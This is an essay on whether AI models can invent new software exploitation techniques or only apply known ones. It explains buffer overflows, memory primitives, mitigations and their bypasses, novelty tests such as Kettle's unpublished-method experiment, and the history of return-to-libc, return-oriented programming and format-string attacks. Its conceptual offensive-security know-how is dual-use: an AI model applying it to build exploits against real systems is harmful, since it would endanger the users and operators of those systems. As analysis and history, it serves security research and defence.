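# Can AI invent new exploitation techniques, or only apply known ones?

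## What is an exploitation technique, and why might AI be unable to invent one?

Software exploitation means making a program do something its makers did not intend, usually by feeding it input they did not expect. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first widely publicized attack to use a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. For decades afterwards, attacking well-defended software this way took rare expertise, but language models changed that in 2026. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that a model built by Anthropic, the authors' employer, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

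Since then, much of the dispute has been about where the methods come from. Some security researchers hold that a model can carry out and combine published attack methods, but cannot invent the new ones that attacking the best-defended software eventually requires. If they are right, a fully updated phone or browser could in time be safe from AI until a human invents a new method.

### From a flaw to an exploit

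A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could misuse. An exploit is the program or input that turns the flaw into something useful to the attacker. People can know about a flaw before anyone knows how to exploit it. According to Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, in the early days of the C language, a program that wrote past the end of its memory crashed, and programmers regarded the crash as an ordinary bug. It became a security problem only when people worked out how to control it.

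They had worked out a technique, which is a method that works for more than one vulnerability. A new technique can make existing flaws exploitable. Theirs did this to code that had seemed merely untidy for years, and once the method was public, thousands of people could repeat it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix available, and an n-day is one whose fix is already public. Attackers can still exploit n-days because many machines go without the fix for a long time. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can also use the fix itself to locate the flaw.

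### Up the ladder

Suppose a web browser has a bug in its image decoder. For certain unusual images, the decoder allocates too little memory and writes the excess data over whatever is in the adjacent memory. On its own, this bug lets an attacker do little more than crash the browser, because the excess data overwrites something arbitrary.

To get further, the attacker needs some control over what the surplus overwrites, and this is the first step that requires a technique. A browser constantly requests and releases memory, and a web page can influence the pattern. In heap spraying, a classic technique, the attacker fills memory with so many copies of chosen data that a stray write will probably hit one.

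If that succeeds, the attacker holds a primitive, a small and dependable ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place. Arm's open-source textbook *Low-Level Software Security for Compiler Developers* (2024) describes weak primitives that put a fixed value at a chosen address, or that reach only a limited distance from a fixed starting point. The most powerful primitive, an arbitrary write, puts any value anywhere in memory. Much of exploit writing involves turning a weak primitive into a stronger one, and many techniques are recipes for doing this in a particular kind of program. This is possible because memory holds many addresses of other memory locations. If an attacker corrupts one of these addresses, the program will make further errors when it uses it, as *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) describes in its survey of three decades of such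 attacks.

The next level is control of the whole program. A running program also stores the addresses of instructions to carry out later, and an attacker who overwrites one of these can redirect the program. Szekeres and colleagues split this into four conditions. The attacker must change a stored code address, know the correct value to put there, get the program to use it, and have suitable instructions waiting at the new address. The original technique met the last condition most directly, by including the attacker's own instructions in the input.

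Some attacks work without changing a code address. If a value in memory records whether the current user is an administrator, changing that value may be enough.

### What stands in the way

Defenders cannot find every flaw, so they also deploy mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Each common mitigation makes a different condition for a successful exploit harder to meet.

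Non-executable memory is a defense that prevents the processor from running the contents of data regions as instructions. In most cases this stopped attackers from running instructions they had injected, though browsers are harder to protect because they generate new machine code as they run JavaScript. Attackers responded with code reuse, which strings together instructions already in the program.

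Address randomization loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who can write to any address then doesn't know where anything is, so Carlini and colleagues call such a write primitive blind. Attackers usually get around this with a second vulnerability that leaks an address.

Before a program jumps to a stored address, control-flow integrity checks whether the program's own logic allows that destination. Schemes differ in how finely they check, and a coarse one still allows many wrong destinations. An attacker who alters only data, as in the administrator example, does not trigger the check.

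A sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking control of a program. The browser runs its image decoder with very few permissions, so an attacker who fully controls the decoder still cannot open the user's files. Escaping the sandbox takes another exploit, which needs a flaw in a different component and its own series of steps to exploit it. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of defence. A hardened target, such as a current browser or phone, combines several mitigations and layers of isolation.

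### The argument

The case for a human bottleneck has three premises.

1. Defenders eventually block every published technique on a hardened target.
2. From then on, an attacker gets through only with a new technique.
3. Language models only recombine what people have published.

Therefore human invention limits what AI can attack.

The history of mitigations lends the argument some plausibility. Non-executable memory defeated the older technique, and people had to invent code reuse in response. Arm's textbook generalizes that each new mitigation leads attackers either to try to get around it, often successfully, or to develop more complicated techniques. Only the more complicated techniques support the argument, because an attacker who finds a gap in one browser's version of a mitigation, or a second flaw that leaks the address it was hiding, has done real work without inventing a technique.

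Published techniques can also keep working for a long time. Szekeres and colleagues concluded in 2013 that real exploits could defeat every protection then in general use, and noted that contestants had broken Google's Chrome four times in the previous year's hacking competitions. Defences have improved since then (control-flow integrity was not among the deployed protections they listed), so their conclusion may not hold for a phone in 2026.

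Much also depends on what "block" means. Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that are hard barriers, which stop an attack unless the attacker finds something extra, from those that are friction, which only make it slow and tedious. They expect friction to become considerably weaker as a defence, since models run at scale get through tedious steps quickly. They class address randomization and non-executable memory as hard barriers that are still worth having. But getting past a hard barrier doesn't necessarily require a new technique. Their own example of defeating address randomization uses a familiar method, adding a second flaw to the chain.

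Mathias Payer, a co-author of the 2013 survey, made the point about friction more strongly in an April 2026 post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*. Payer writes that AI agents have learned from research papers on exploitation techniques, conference talks and many write-ups of capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking competitions with planted flaws. Payer's key finding is that these agents "render tedious mitigations useless", because they can run each attempt, look at the result and improve the exploit step by step until a crash becomes a full exploit chain. In 2025, by contrast, people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report bugs, and many of the reported bugs were ones nobody could trigger. Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity.

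This claim applies to mitigations that an attacker can get past with enough patience. It does not extend to defences with no known bypass, and Payer takes no position on whether an agent that learned from published work could add to that work. Someone who believes in the human bottleneck could therefore accept the whole post. The post reports no new measurements, so it is best read as an expert's interpretation of results that other people had presented.

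### Who believes it

A post by Root Evidence, a security company, comes closest to making the argument in full. It predicts that AI will clear out the easier vulnerabilities but leave some that will take human experts to find, the "artisan" researchers of the title. The anonymous author is "skeptical that AI will reliably discover entirely new attack techniques", at least before humans do. That prediction would still hold if an AI invented a technique now and then, or shortly after a human had. The post gives no reason for the scepticism beyond the author's long experience, and its examples of techniques mix methods, such as heap spraying and code reuse, with kinds of flaw, such as use-after-free errors and heap overflows.

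Other writers place the human advantage elsewhere. Snyk's *AI vulnerability research* places it in ideation, "the biggest moat for human researchers". This means deciding what to target and how, which depends on taste in problems as much as on inventing methods. The article grants that models are good at summarizing what is already known. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that if everyone hunts for bugs with the same few models, everyone has the same blind spots. That could be true even if each model were highly inventive. Sprague runs HackerOne, whose business is connecting companies with human bug hunters, so it seems reasonable to discount this warning somewhat.

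Human researchers were advised to move to harder problems before the present models existed. In Zero Day Engineering's *VXCON2024 Keynote* (2024), the exploit developer Alisa Esage told them to concentrate on non-trivial exploits and on vulnerabilities whose abstract pattern nobody yet knows. Her long-range forecast was gloomier. She predicted that automation would drive the remaining flaws so deep that people could not always follow, which would mean that even the harder work does not stay human.

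*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 essay by Thomas and Erin Ptacek, predicts that AI agents will soon take over most of the field. It also relays an objection from an unnamed researcher, described as the smartest vulnerability researcher the narrator knows. This person agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in more or less everything, but considers that only settled science, variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and whether agents can recreate any of them is an open question.

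The objection points to a lack of documentation rather than a lack of invention, which has different implications. A technique that a few exploit developers keep secret is missing from a model's training data, but it is not new to the world. An agent that found it unaided would have done what its first discoverer did, though hardly anyone would be able to notice.

### Who rejects it

The blunt claim that models only recombine known techniques is easiest to find in the writing of people who reject it. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, James Kettle (2026) describes unnamed experts who say that AI cannot do original security research. Kettle, who directs research at the web security company PortSwigger, built a system to test this and concluded that AI "absolutely" can, though a human in the loop still added a great deal.

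The Ptaceks mainly dispute a different premise, that exploits require new techniques. "Most exploit development isn't new science", they write. They estimate that researchers spend 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and note that in 15 years of paid work the most consequential findings tended to be the boring ones. A model has already been trained on the documented kinds of flaw and the known ways of strengthening a primitive, and an exploit either works or does not, so the agent can check its own attempts and keep going. The Ptaceks treat a stack of sandboxes as the same puzzle repeated several times. One of their friends, at a large vendor, disagreed about this and expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even once flaws became easy to find. The percentages are an experienced practitioner's impression, and the essay is a forecast. Its case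 is strongest for ordinary software, while the argument about human invention concerns the hardest targets.

The same gap weakens a reply from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the common complaint that language models lack creativity and mostly reflect their training data. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* argues that this hardly matters for much security work, because most vulnerabilities found each year are variants of familiar patterns, entirely new classes are uncommon, and exploit writers build from reusable parts. Even if all of this is true, exploiting a hardened phone can still require the rare exception.

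Some readers of the security firm Calif made a similar complaint. Calif had observed that whenever AI gains an ability, people name something else that only humans can do, and that exploit development had just stopped being an example. The readers replied that the exploit in question was the sort people wrote in the 1990s, against a target without modern defences, and that full chains against iOS or Chrome were another matter. Their objection is partly about difficulty, which further progress could overcome. To argue that AI cannot invent techniques, one would have to identify a kind of step that no amount of skill with published methods can supply.

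Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used bug-finding tool American Fuzzy Lop, accepts in a podcast interview that computers now do vulnerability research at least as well as people, and for much less money (Security Cryptography Whatever, *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf*, 2026). But he questions how much is at stake, because most companies that suffer a break-in are not attacked through a zero-day, and they have long struggled with more mundane problems such as installing fixes and knowing what machines they own. If he is right, even a real human monopoly on new techniques would protect fewer people than the argument suggests.

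The objection that believers in the bottleneck will find hardest to answer accepts that models recombine known ideas. Devansh, in *On LLMs and vuln research*, observes that vulnerability research has always been compositional. Many bugs that seem new are familiar ideas combined in an unusual place, where two components disagree or an assumption fails. Humans notice these combinations using intuition built over years, and models can now use computing power to search for them. If people also invent techniques this way, then human inventors only recombine too, and this limit in models is no reason to expect that a human will invent the next technique.

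## What makes a technique new?

Security researchers use the word "new" for achievements of very different sizes. In February 2022, Google offered a $20,000 bonus for Linux exploits that used a novel technique. *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (Vela, 2022) gave the example of using a previously unknown object in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to strengthen a weak primitive. Two months later, *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), also by a Google employee, applied a much stricter standard. Of the 58 zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2021, Stone thought only two stood out as novel.

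Depending on what counts as new, the claim that AI cannot invent new techniques could mean that it can't do something good exploit developers do fairly often, or something most of them never do.

### A scale of novelty

Finding a new vulnerability of a known kind involves the least novelty. One zero-day in Stone's review was a flaw in Chrome's audio code that let two parts of the browser use the same piece of memory at the same time. Attackers had exploited a very similar mistake elsewhere in the audio code in 2019. The later flaw was still a discovery, but anyone who had studied the earlier one knew what to look for. The results that Carlini and colleagues reported make it hard to argue that AI cannot make this kind of discovery.

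Another kind of novelty is a new exploit for a single vulnerability. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes how two models wrote more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. AI can therefore write new exploits, at least for small programs. Heelan calls the overall exploit chains novel, but only by definition, because nobody else knew about the flaw. The exploits got past the mitigations through gaps that human exploit developers already use. Heelan agrees that they broke no mitigation in a new and general way, but adds that human developers don't usually do so for each exploit either.

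A variant uses a known technique with a different component or in a different setting. In the first three months of Google's expanded Linux programme, every submission used the kernel's message queues, a facility for passing data between programs, to leak information. Using another kernel object to do the same job would be a variant, and might also have earned Vela's bonus. Variants can matter a good deal in practice, because if defenders block a technique by making message queues useless for it, a different object could bring the technique back. The argument for a human bottleneck depends on defenders eventually blocking every published technique, including its variants. The argument is therefore weaker if models can produce variants, even if they can produce nothing more.

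A transferable technique works for other vulnerabilities, including ones that nobody has found yet. Attackers have used return-oriented programming, a form of code reuse, with many unrelated flaws. Microsoft's *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) explains that the company pays much more for a technique than for a single vulnerability because learning about a technique helps it defend against an entire class of attack. The argument for a human bottleneck is mostly about this level.

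A new attack class, which rests on a broken assumption that many products share, is at the top of the scale. A recent candidate is what Kettle calls shared-parser confusion. Some web servers use the same code to read the requests they receive and the responses they pass on, so an attacker may be able to trigger features meant only for responses by sending a request. Kettle's automated system proposed the idea, and Kettle validated it. Kettle expects it to yield notable attacks for years, but until it does, calling it a class is partly a forecast. Even if AI never invents an attack class, that would not necessarily protect anybody, because an attacker may need only a transferable technique.

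The hardest distinction to draw is between a variant and a transferable technique. Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* (2013) are unusually precise about it, requiring that a method apply to at least one common class of memory corruption. A single vulnerability that leaks an address does not count as a bypass of address randomization, and reusing code that is already executable does not count as a bypass of non-executable memory. An exploit may rely on known methods, provided that a novel one is "an integral and required component". The same standard seems right for AI-written exploits. An exploit can consist almost entirely of known methods and still contain a new technique, if it fails without that technique.

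### New to whom?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it first. It is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl still had to think of it. Boden would be less impressed if an adult had been discussing the topic with the girl and had introduced some of the key ideas.

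Independent discovery of this sort happens in exploitation too. When James Forshaw won Microsoft's first $100,000 bounty, a Microsoft engineer, Thomas Garnier, had also found a variant of the same attack. The bounty terms exclude anything Microsoft already knows, so a strict reading might have reduced Forshaw's award. Microsoft paid in full because of the quality of the submission and the further variants in it.

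The human bottleneck depends on psychological creativity (having an idea that is new to the model), though people tend to debate it as a question of historical creativity (having an idea no one has had before). If a model works out a method by itself, no human inventor was necessary, even if an intelligence agency has had the same method for ten years.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. People combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. They explore a style of thinking and find ideas that it always allowed. She compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Occasionally they change the rules of the style, which makes previously inconceivable thoughts possible.

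In these terms, an exploit chain is a combination, and searching the kernel for an object that can replace a message queue is exploration. Code reuse changed a rule, because until then attackers had supplied their own instructions.

These categories don't line up with the scale of novelty. A combination may produce a technique that works on hundreds of programs, while a change of rule may help against only one. The same invention can also often fit more than one category. Code reuse changed a rule, but one could equally call it a combination of two familiar things, a corrupted code address and instructions already in the program. Anyone who claims that models only combine, and never transform, therefore needs to say which description counts.

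Boden thought computers could easily produce ideas but would find it hard to judge them. A program could generate novel combinations "till Kingdom come", but few would be of any interest. Programs that evolved pictures needed a person to pick out the good ones, whereas a program for locating leaks in oil pipelines could apply a clear criterion itself. Exploitation is more like the pipeline case, because a verifier can automatically check whether an exploit works. People still have to judge whether it is new.

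### Tests of novelty

Most claims of novelty rest on a search for earlier work. Microsoft requires that a method be absent from "prior works". Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays for Linux kernel exploits, requires people who claim a novel technique to explain why it is novel, and Google decides whether it is. Kettle searched the web for shared-parser confusion and found that it partly overlapped with an attack on the Apache web server by Orange Tsai, who had not generalized it to other servers. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) judged some of the methods in AI-written Android exploits to be novel and compared them with the closest earlier work they knew of.

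It is hard to tell whether a technique is new because skilled attackers keep their best methods to themselves. A well-documented case is Flame, spyware discovered in 2012 that used a forged signature to pass itself off as a Windows security update. The forgery depended on producing two files with the same MD5 fingerprint, a short code that is supposed to identify a file. Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had published an attack of this kind in June 2009 and at first assumed that Flame's makers had used it. According to CWI, his analysis showed that they had used a variant unknown in the open literature. Stevens thought it reasonable to assume that they were already developing it before June 2009. *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware* (Fillinger and Stevens, 2016) later reconstructed more of the method from the one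 available example.

If a model had proposed the same variant in 2011, a thorough reviewer would have found no record of it and concluded that it was new. Stone's count has the same problem. It covers only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, so it may leave out the attackers with the most original methods.

A method can also be missing from the literature because it is too obvious to write up. The US Supreme Court observed in *KSR v. Teleflex*, a 2007 patent case, that in many fields there may be little discussion of obvious techniques or combinations.

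Another common test is whether the result surprises an expert. Heelan's hardest task combined several modern mitigations with a sandbox. One model found a solution that Heelan had not seen before and could not find written up anywhere. But Heelan would not be surprised if professional exploit developers and players in hacking competitions already knew it. One expert's surprise is therefore weak evidence that a technique is new. Less experienced people are even easier to surprise. When Kettle asked a model for novel attacks on web servers, even the best early suggestions were unoriginal, though obscure enough that they "might look novel to someone new to the field".

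It is also easy to confuse being surprised by an exploit with admiring it. Stone singled out two zero-days. One began with an integer overflow, a long-familiar kind of arithmetic error, and stood out for its sophisticated exploit. The other escaped a sandbox using only logic errors, with no memory corruption. Stone calls this one of the few times anyone had seen such an escape in a real attack, so it was rare but not unprecedented.

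Transfer to other targets is a more objective test. Kettle treats it as a great sign if a method works on several different web servers, because a method that works on only one may just reflect a mistake by that server's programmers. Vela was looking for techniques that people could plug into other exploits to get immediate access to the kernel. But transfer measures how general a method is, and the oldest techniques are among the most general, so an established technique like heap spraying would pass easily. A new technique can also fail the test if nobody has tried it on a second target yet or the right one is hard to obtain.

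Finally, some researchers want proof on a real system. Kettle points out that it is easy to get a model to read a server's code and produce original attacks that would fail in any realistic deployment, so Kettle treats a method as only a lead until it works on a live website belonging to someone else. This test is good at filtering out worthless ideas, but it doesn't help distinguish new methods from old ones. All 58 exploits in Stone's review worked on real systems, and Stone judged nearly all of them standard. The test can also exclude correct ideas that lack a suitable target. Kettle's system found evidence of another possible attack class, in which one request produces two responses, but failed to exploit it anywhere.

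### Invention or recall?

A model's suggestion may also be repeated from its training data. The leading AI companies do not disclose everything they train on, so outsiders cannot search it for the source, which could be an obscure conference talk or a forum post in a language the reviewer doesn't read. In Kettle's early trials, which asked only for novel techniques, many of the suggestions appeared to come straight from Kettle's own past research. Kettle could recognize them after four years of work on the subject, but a reviewer from a neighbouring field might not have.

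Disconnecting a model from the internet only slightly helps to show that its techniques are new. Shehada and Qian disabled web search so that their agents could not copy published exploits, but they acknowledge that the agents may have drawn on techniques already prominent in their training data. They also note that OpenAI had reported novel techniques in Linux kernel exploits without giving technical details. Such claims may well be true, but nobody outside the company can compare the techniques with earlier work.

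A reviewer who searches the literature and finds no match for a model's technique cannot tell whether the model invented it. If only a few secretive attackers know the technique, it is probably absent from the training data, and the model has invented it in Boden's psychological sense. If the technique comes from an obscure public source that the search missed, the model may have invented nothing.

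A better test would use a method known to exist and to be unpublished. Kettle had invented and tried out such a method but never published it. Large websites often put one server in front of another, and it's useful for a researcher to know whether the front server alters what visitors send before passing it on. Kettle had noticed that the server behind rejects input above a certain length, and that alterations usually change the input's length, so a researcher can use the limit to detect alterations.

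Kettle asked models how to detect such alterations and recorded how often they came up with the ruler. Kettle started with an open question, then asked about a particular kind of alteration and ruled out an easy but often unavailable solution. In another version, Kettle gave the models inspiration in the form of an older method of Kettle's own that had led to the ruler.

This design has two large advantages. The models had no published account to recall, unless someone else had written up the idea without Kettle noticing. Kettle also already knew that the method worked, so grading the answers required no argument about their quality.

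The experiment has weaknesses too. The experimenter writes the question and may give away part of the answer, which is Boden's point about the girl and *Macbeth*. Narrowing the problem and excluding a rival solution are both hints, although a human supervisor might well give a junior colleague the same ones. A model that proposed another original method would score nothing. The experiment used only one technique, which can be described in a sentence, so it is weak evidence about inventions that take months of work. It is also hard to repeat, because models trained after Kettle published the ruler in August 2026 may reproduce it from their training data. A proper benchmark would need many researchers to hold back good ideas, which is a lot to ask because their reputations depend on publishing them.

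### Would human inventions pass?

Devansh argues that vulnerability research has always combined existing ideas, in reply to the objection that none of this matters because models only recombine. Devansh's claim is easy to check against particular human inventions.

If recombining existing elements didn't count as new, Kettle's ruler, return-oriented programming and Flame's forgery would all fail the test. Kettle adapted the ruler from a method he had used two years earlier, which compared a server's response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and a name one character longer. Return-oriented programming runs instructions that are already in the program. Flame's forgery belonged to a family of attacks that academics were also developing.

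The same problem arose much earlier in patent law. In *KSR v. Teleflex*, the Supreme Court held that combining an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor was obvious, but it refused to treat combination as disqualifying in itself. Most if not all inventions "rely upon building blocks long since uncovered". A court must ask whether the result is more than the predictable use of known elements according to their established functions.

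The Court illustrated this with some of its earlier cases. It had rejected a patent on a paving machine with a radiant-heat burner attached, because the burner and the machine each did only what they would have done separately. In another case, it upheld a patent on a battery made of known materials, which worked together unexpectedly well despite earlier warnings against using them.

This carries over to exploitation reasonably well. Combining an address leak with a memory write is like the paving machine, since each part does what everyone knew it could do. Return-oriented programming is closer to the battery, because it carries out an attack using fragments of code that programmers wrote for ordinary purposes.

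The comparison is imperfect because patent law judges obviousness by reference to a person of ordinary skill, and it isn't clear who that is in a field where a few hundred people may know how to attack a modern phone. The Court also warned about hindsight, and good exploitation techniques tend to look obvious once someone has explained them. The Court added that if there are only a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a person who tries them and succeeds has probably shown ordinary skill. By that reasoning, a model that tests every known kernel object until one works has found a variant, even if the search was enormous.

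A critic can still argue that the greatest human inventions changed a rule of the field and that models will not do this. This objection is better than the complaint about recombination because we can check it against particular cases.

### A standard for people and models

A technique is new if it works for more than one vulnerability, specialists have searched published work without finding it, and it does more than swap one component of the closest published method for another that does the same job. A method that fails only the last test is a variant. A new technique should also have worked against a realistic target with the usual defences switched on. When a model invents the technique, the people reporting the result need to say what hints they gave the model and publish enough detail for others to look for earlier versions.

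A technique that meets this standard is new to the public record, although someone may have used it in secret before. If a model produced the technique, it may still have recalled it rather than invented it, a possibility that testing on unpublished methods can reduce. The standard applies equally to people and models, whether they arrived at the technique by combining ideas, exploring or changing the rules.

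## What did earlier new techniques make possible?

The argument for a human bottleneck depends on invention being rare and necessary. Past inventions give some evidence about how rare it is and who benefits once an invention is public. Code reuse is the best-documented case because its inventors argued about it on public mailing lists and academics later worked out who contributed what.

### Reusing whole functions

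In the original kind of buffer-overflow attack, the attacker put their own instructions into the input. The overflow usually happened on the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps the working data of each function (a piece of code that does one job) and the address to return to when the function finishes.

On 13 April 1997, Alexander Peslyak, a programmer better known as Solar Designer, released a patch meant to stop these attacks on Linux by preventing the processor from running anything on the stack (Solar Designer, *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*, 1997). Two weeks later Newsham (1997), in *Re: Smashing the Stack: prevention?*, objected that this kind of change protects only against current exploits. Most programs contain code that reloads some saved values from the stack and then returns to a stored address. An attacker who controls the stack controls those values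 and the address, and can make the program "thread through segments of existing code". Newsham gave no working example, but thought this would be "just a simple matter of coding", though much harder than the usual overflow.

In June, Solar Designer's *Non-executable stack patch* (1997) named what he thought was probably the best way around the patch, though he had not yet tried it. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes a function that runs any command it receives. The attacker can therefore make the program call that function and supply only the command, which is data. In August, Solar Designer published two working exploits of this kind in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997). People now call the method return-to-libc.

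Solar Designer's demonstration was new, but he acknowledged that the idea had come up on the Linux kernel mailing list a few months earlier. One of the exploits used an overflow that he described as old and well known. In the same message, he fixed the patch by moving libc to addresses that most overflows of the time could not write, though he admitted that a determined attacker might still succeed.

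In January 1998, Rafal Wojtczuk described two general ways to bypass the patch in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch*. Solar Designer replied that the patch could be bypassed, but that there was still reason to use it.

Others extended the method over the next few years. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues credit John McDonald with calling several library functions in a row on SPARC processors in 1999, and Newsham and Nergal (Wojtczuk's pseudonym) with doing so on the more common x86 processors in 2000 and 2001. McDonald also found that an attacker could first call a library function that makes a region of memory executable, and then run injected code there in the old way. Where the operating system allowed this, the attacker needed to borrow only a little of the program's code.

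### From fragments to a general method

Around 2005, return-to-libc stopped working on new 64-bit processors. These processors enforced non-executable memory in hardware, and programs on them passed inputs to functions in registers (small storage slots inside the processor) instead of on the stack. An attacker who controlled the stack could still make the program jump to a library function, but could no longer choose the function's inputs.

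Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, solved this by borrowing fragments of existing code, each a few instructions long. Some fragments move a value from the stack into a register before returning, so the attacker can run these first and then call the library function. Krahmer also released a small tool that searched a running program for suitable fragments and put them in order.

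The goal of calling a library function came from Solar Designer, and Newsham had described the chaining in 1997. Krahmer called the technique "probably not entirely new" because someone who saw a preview had pointed out McDonald's similar work on SPARC. Krahmer added the tool and a systematic method that worked on the new processors.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that attackers could carry out any computation despite non-executable memory, without calling a single library function. Shacham combined fragments of two or three instructions into "gadgets", each doing one small job, such as adding two numbers or choosing what to do next. This invalidated two reasons defenders still had for thinking that non-executable memory limited attackers: calling one function after another allows no loops or decisions, and a library's maintainers could remove its most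 dangerous functions.

Many of the fragments were sequences that no programmer or compiler had intended. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, and Shacham compares them to English written without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts in the wrong place will find words the author never wrote, such as "dress" inside "address" or "head" across "the address". Shacham's search program found thousands of usable sequences in one version of libc, so removing a few functions would not have helped.

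Shacham called the method return-oriented programming, as a joke. He had borrowed the chaining and the short fragments, and named Krahmer's work as the closest to his own. The new parts were the hidden instructions, the search for them, and the demonstration that the fragments were enough to build any program. Even the people involved find it hard to say exactly what was new. In his 2007 paper, Shacham stresses that Krahmer's exploits still depended on library functions, while Roemer and colleagues, including Shacham, credit Krahmer as the first to use only short fragments.

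Shacham thought that the method depended on the peculiarities of x86. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote in *When Good Instructions Go Bad* (Buchanan, Roemer et al., 2008) that it was "both more general and a greater threat than the author appreciated". They had carried the method over to SPARC, where every instruction has the same length and there are no hidden instructions to find. Instead, they used the endings of ordinary functions, and the Solaris version of the library had more than 4,000 of these. They also wrote a compiler that turned ordinary-looking programs into chains of gadgets.

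None of the processor features that Shacham had relied on existed on SPARC, so the group had to invent new ways of passing values between fragments. But unlike Newsham's readers in 1997, they knew what they were trying to build and had good reason to think it might be possible. By 2010, researchers had adapted the technique to four more processor families, including the ARM chips used in phones.

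### What code reuse opened, and to whom

The clearest example of a target that Shacham's method opened up is the Sequoia AVC Advantage, a voting machine designed in the early 1980s. It kept its software in permanent memory, and its circuitry blocked instructions from anywhere else. Researchers at Princeton had worked out how the machine operated but could not inject code into it, and they brought in the San Diego group when they heard about the method. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues built a chain from 16 kilobytes of the machine's own software that could shift any fraction of votes between candidates. The attack worked the first time they tried it on the real hardware.

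They say that their attack would have been impossible without return-oriented programming. This seems right for an attack that uses only a memory cartridge, as theirs did. But a separate study of the same machine had already found a way to make it do anything, by replacing the chips that held the software. The machine could already be attacked, and the new technique made this easier.

The invention also accounted for a small share of the effort. Checkoway and colleagues reported that the whole project took less than 16 person-months, and estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000. Much of the work went into tracing circuits, disassembling software and building a simulator. Even with a published technique, applying it to an obscure machine still took substantial work, which AI agents could reduce without inventing anything.

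Several groups proposed detecting return-oriented programming by its unusual number of return instructions. *Escape From Return-Oriented Programming* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2010) then described a version that used no return instructions. Roemer and colleagues recommended control-flow integrity as a sounder defence.

Meanwhile, the method spread to commercial tools and training. According to Roemer and colleagues, Immunity Debugger, a commercial program for exploit writers, supported it by 2010. In April of that year, Memelli (2010) announced in *Return Oriented Exploitation (ROP)* that the training company OffSec had added the method to a course, less than three years after it had been a research result. The course used an existing exploit that the instructors had adapted to a better-protected version of Windows.

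By 2011 a program could do much of the work. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) built Q, a system that rewrites exploits that modern defences would stop so that they get past those defences. Earlier efforts had mostly relied on libraries of a megabyte or more, whose locations operating systems had since begun to randomize. Q used the small amounts of code that those systems still left in fixed places. It could build chains of code fragments from 80% of the Linux programs over 20 kilobytes that it was tested on, and it upgraded nine real exploits for Linux and Windows. When the obvious fragment was missing, Q searched for a combination of others with the same effect, and it found fragments that a person might overlook.

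Q analysed what each fragment did and searched through combinations, without using machine learning. It could not have invented return-oriented programming, but the technique was already known.

Roemer and colleagues write that Shacham's generalization, the ability to compute anything without injected code, has practical value only where software cannot make memory executable, as on the voting machine and the iPhone. On most computers, attackers could get by with McDonald's shortcut, a partial version of the idea that had been public since 1999. For those cases, Roemer and colleagues write that it is the earlier researchers "who should get the credit, not we".

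The original idea of code reuse may not have been entirely new either. According to *Exploit Programming*, readers of the early overflow tutorials tended to miss that those attacks already relied on the program's own code to copy the attacker's data into place and jump to the attacker's code. Attackers were already using the program's code without much thought, and code reuse built the whole attack from it.

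### Format strings

The format-string attack turned a common programming habit into a serious flaw. C programs usually print text with functions that take a template containing placeholders, plus the values to fill them. Anyone who has written even a little C will have met these functions, according to Dr. Dobb's. To print text a user typed, a programmer should supply a template with one placeholder and pass the user's text as the value. Many took a shortcut and passed the user's text as the template.

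For ordinary text, both ways give the same result. But if the user's text contains placeholders, the function uses whatever is in memory as the missing values. This lets an attacker read memory, and one rarely used placeholder, which writes a number, lets the attacker change it too. A line of code that had seemed merely sloppy could therefore provide both a read and a write primitive.

In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had already recorded a command-shell crash caused by this mistake while feeding random input to Unix programs. Meer (2010), in *Memory Corruption Attacks, The (almost) Complete History*, dates the first public disclosure of the flaw as a security problem to September 1999, when Tymm Twillman reported it in the file server ProFTPD. The flaw attracted wide attention only in June 2000, after someone released an exploit for another file server,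 WU-FTPD, under a title claiming that the program had been open to remote takeover since at least 1994. Newsham, who had anticipated return-oriented programming three years earlier, wrote the fullest explanation of the flaw that September.

Once attackers could write to memory, the rest of the exploit was mostly familiar, because they changed stored addresses much as they had with overflows. The new insight was that a template is a set of instructions, so a user who controls the template controls part of the program.

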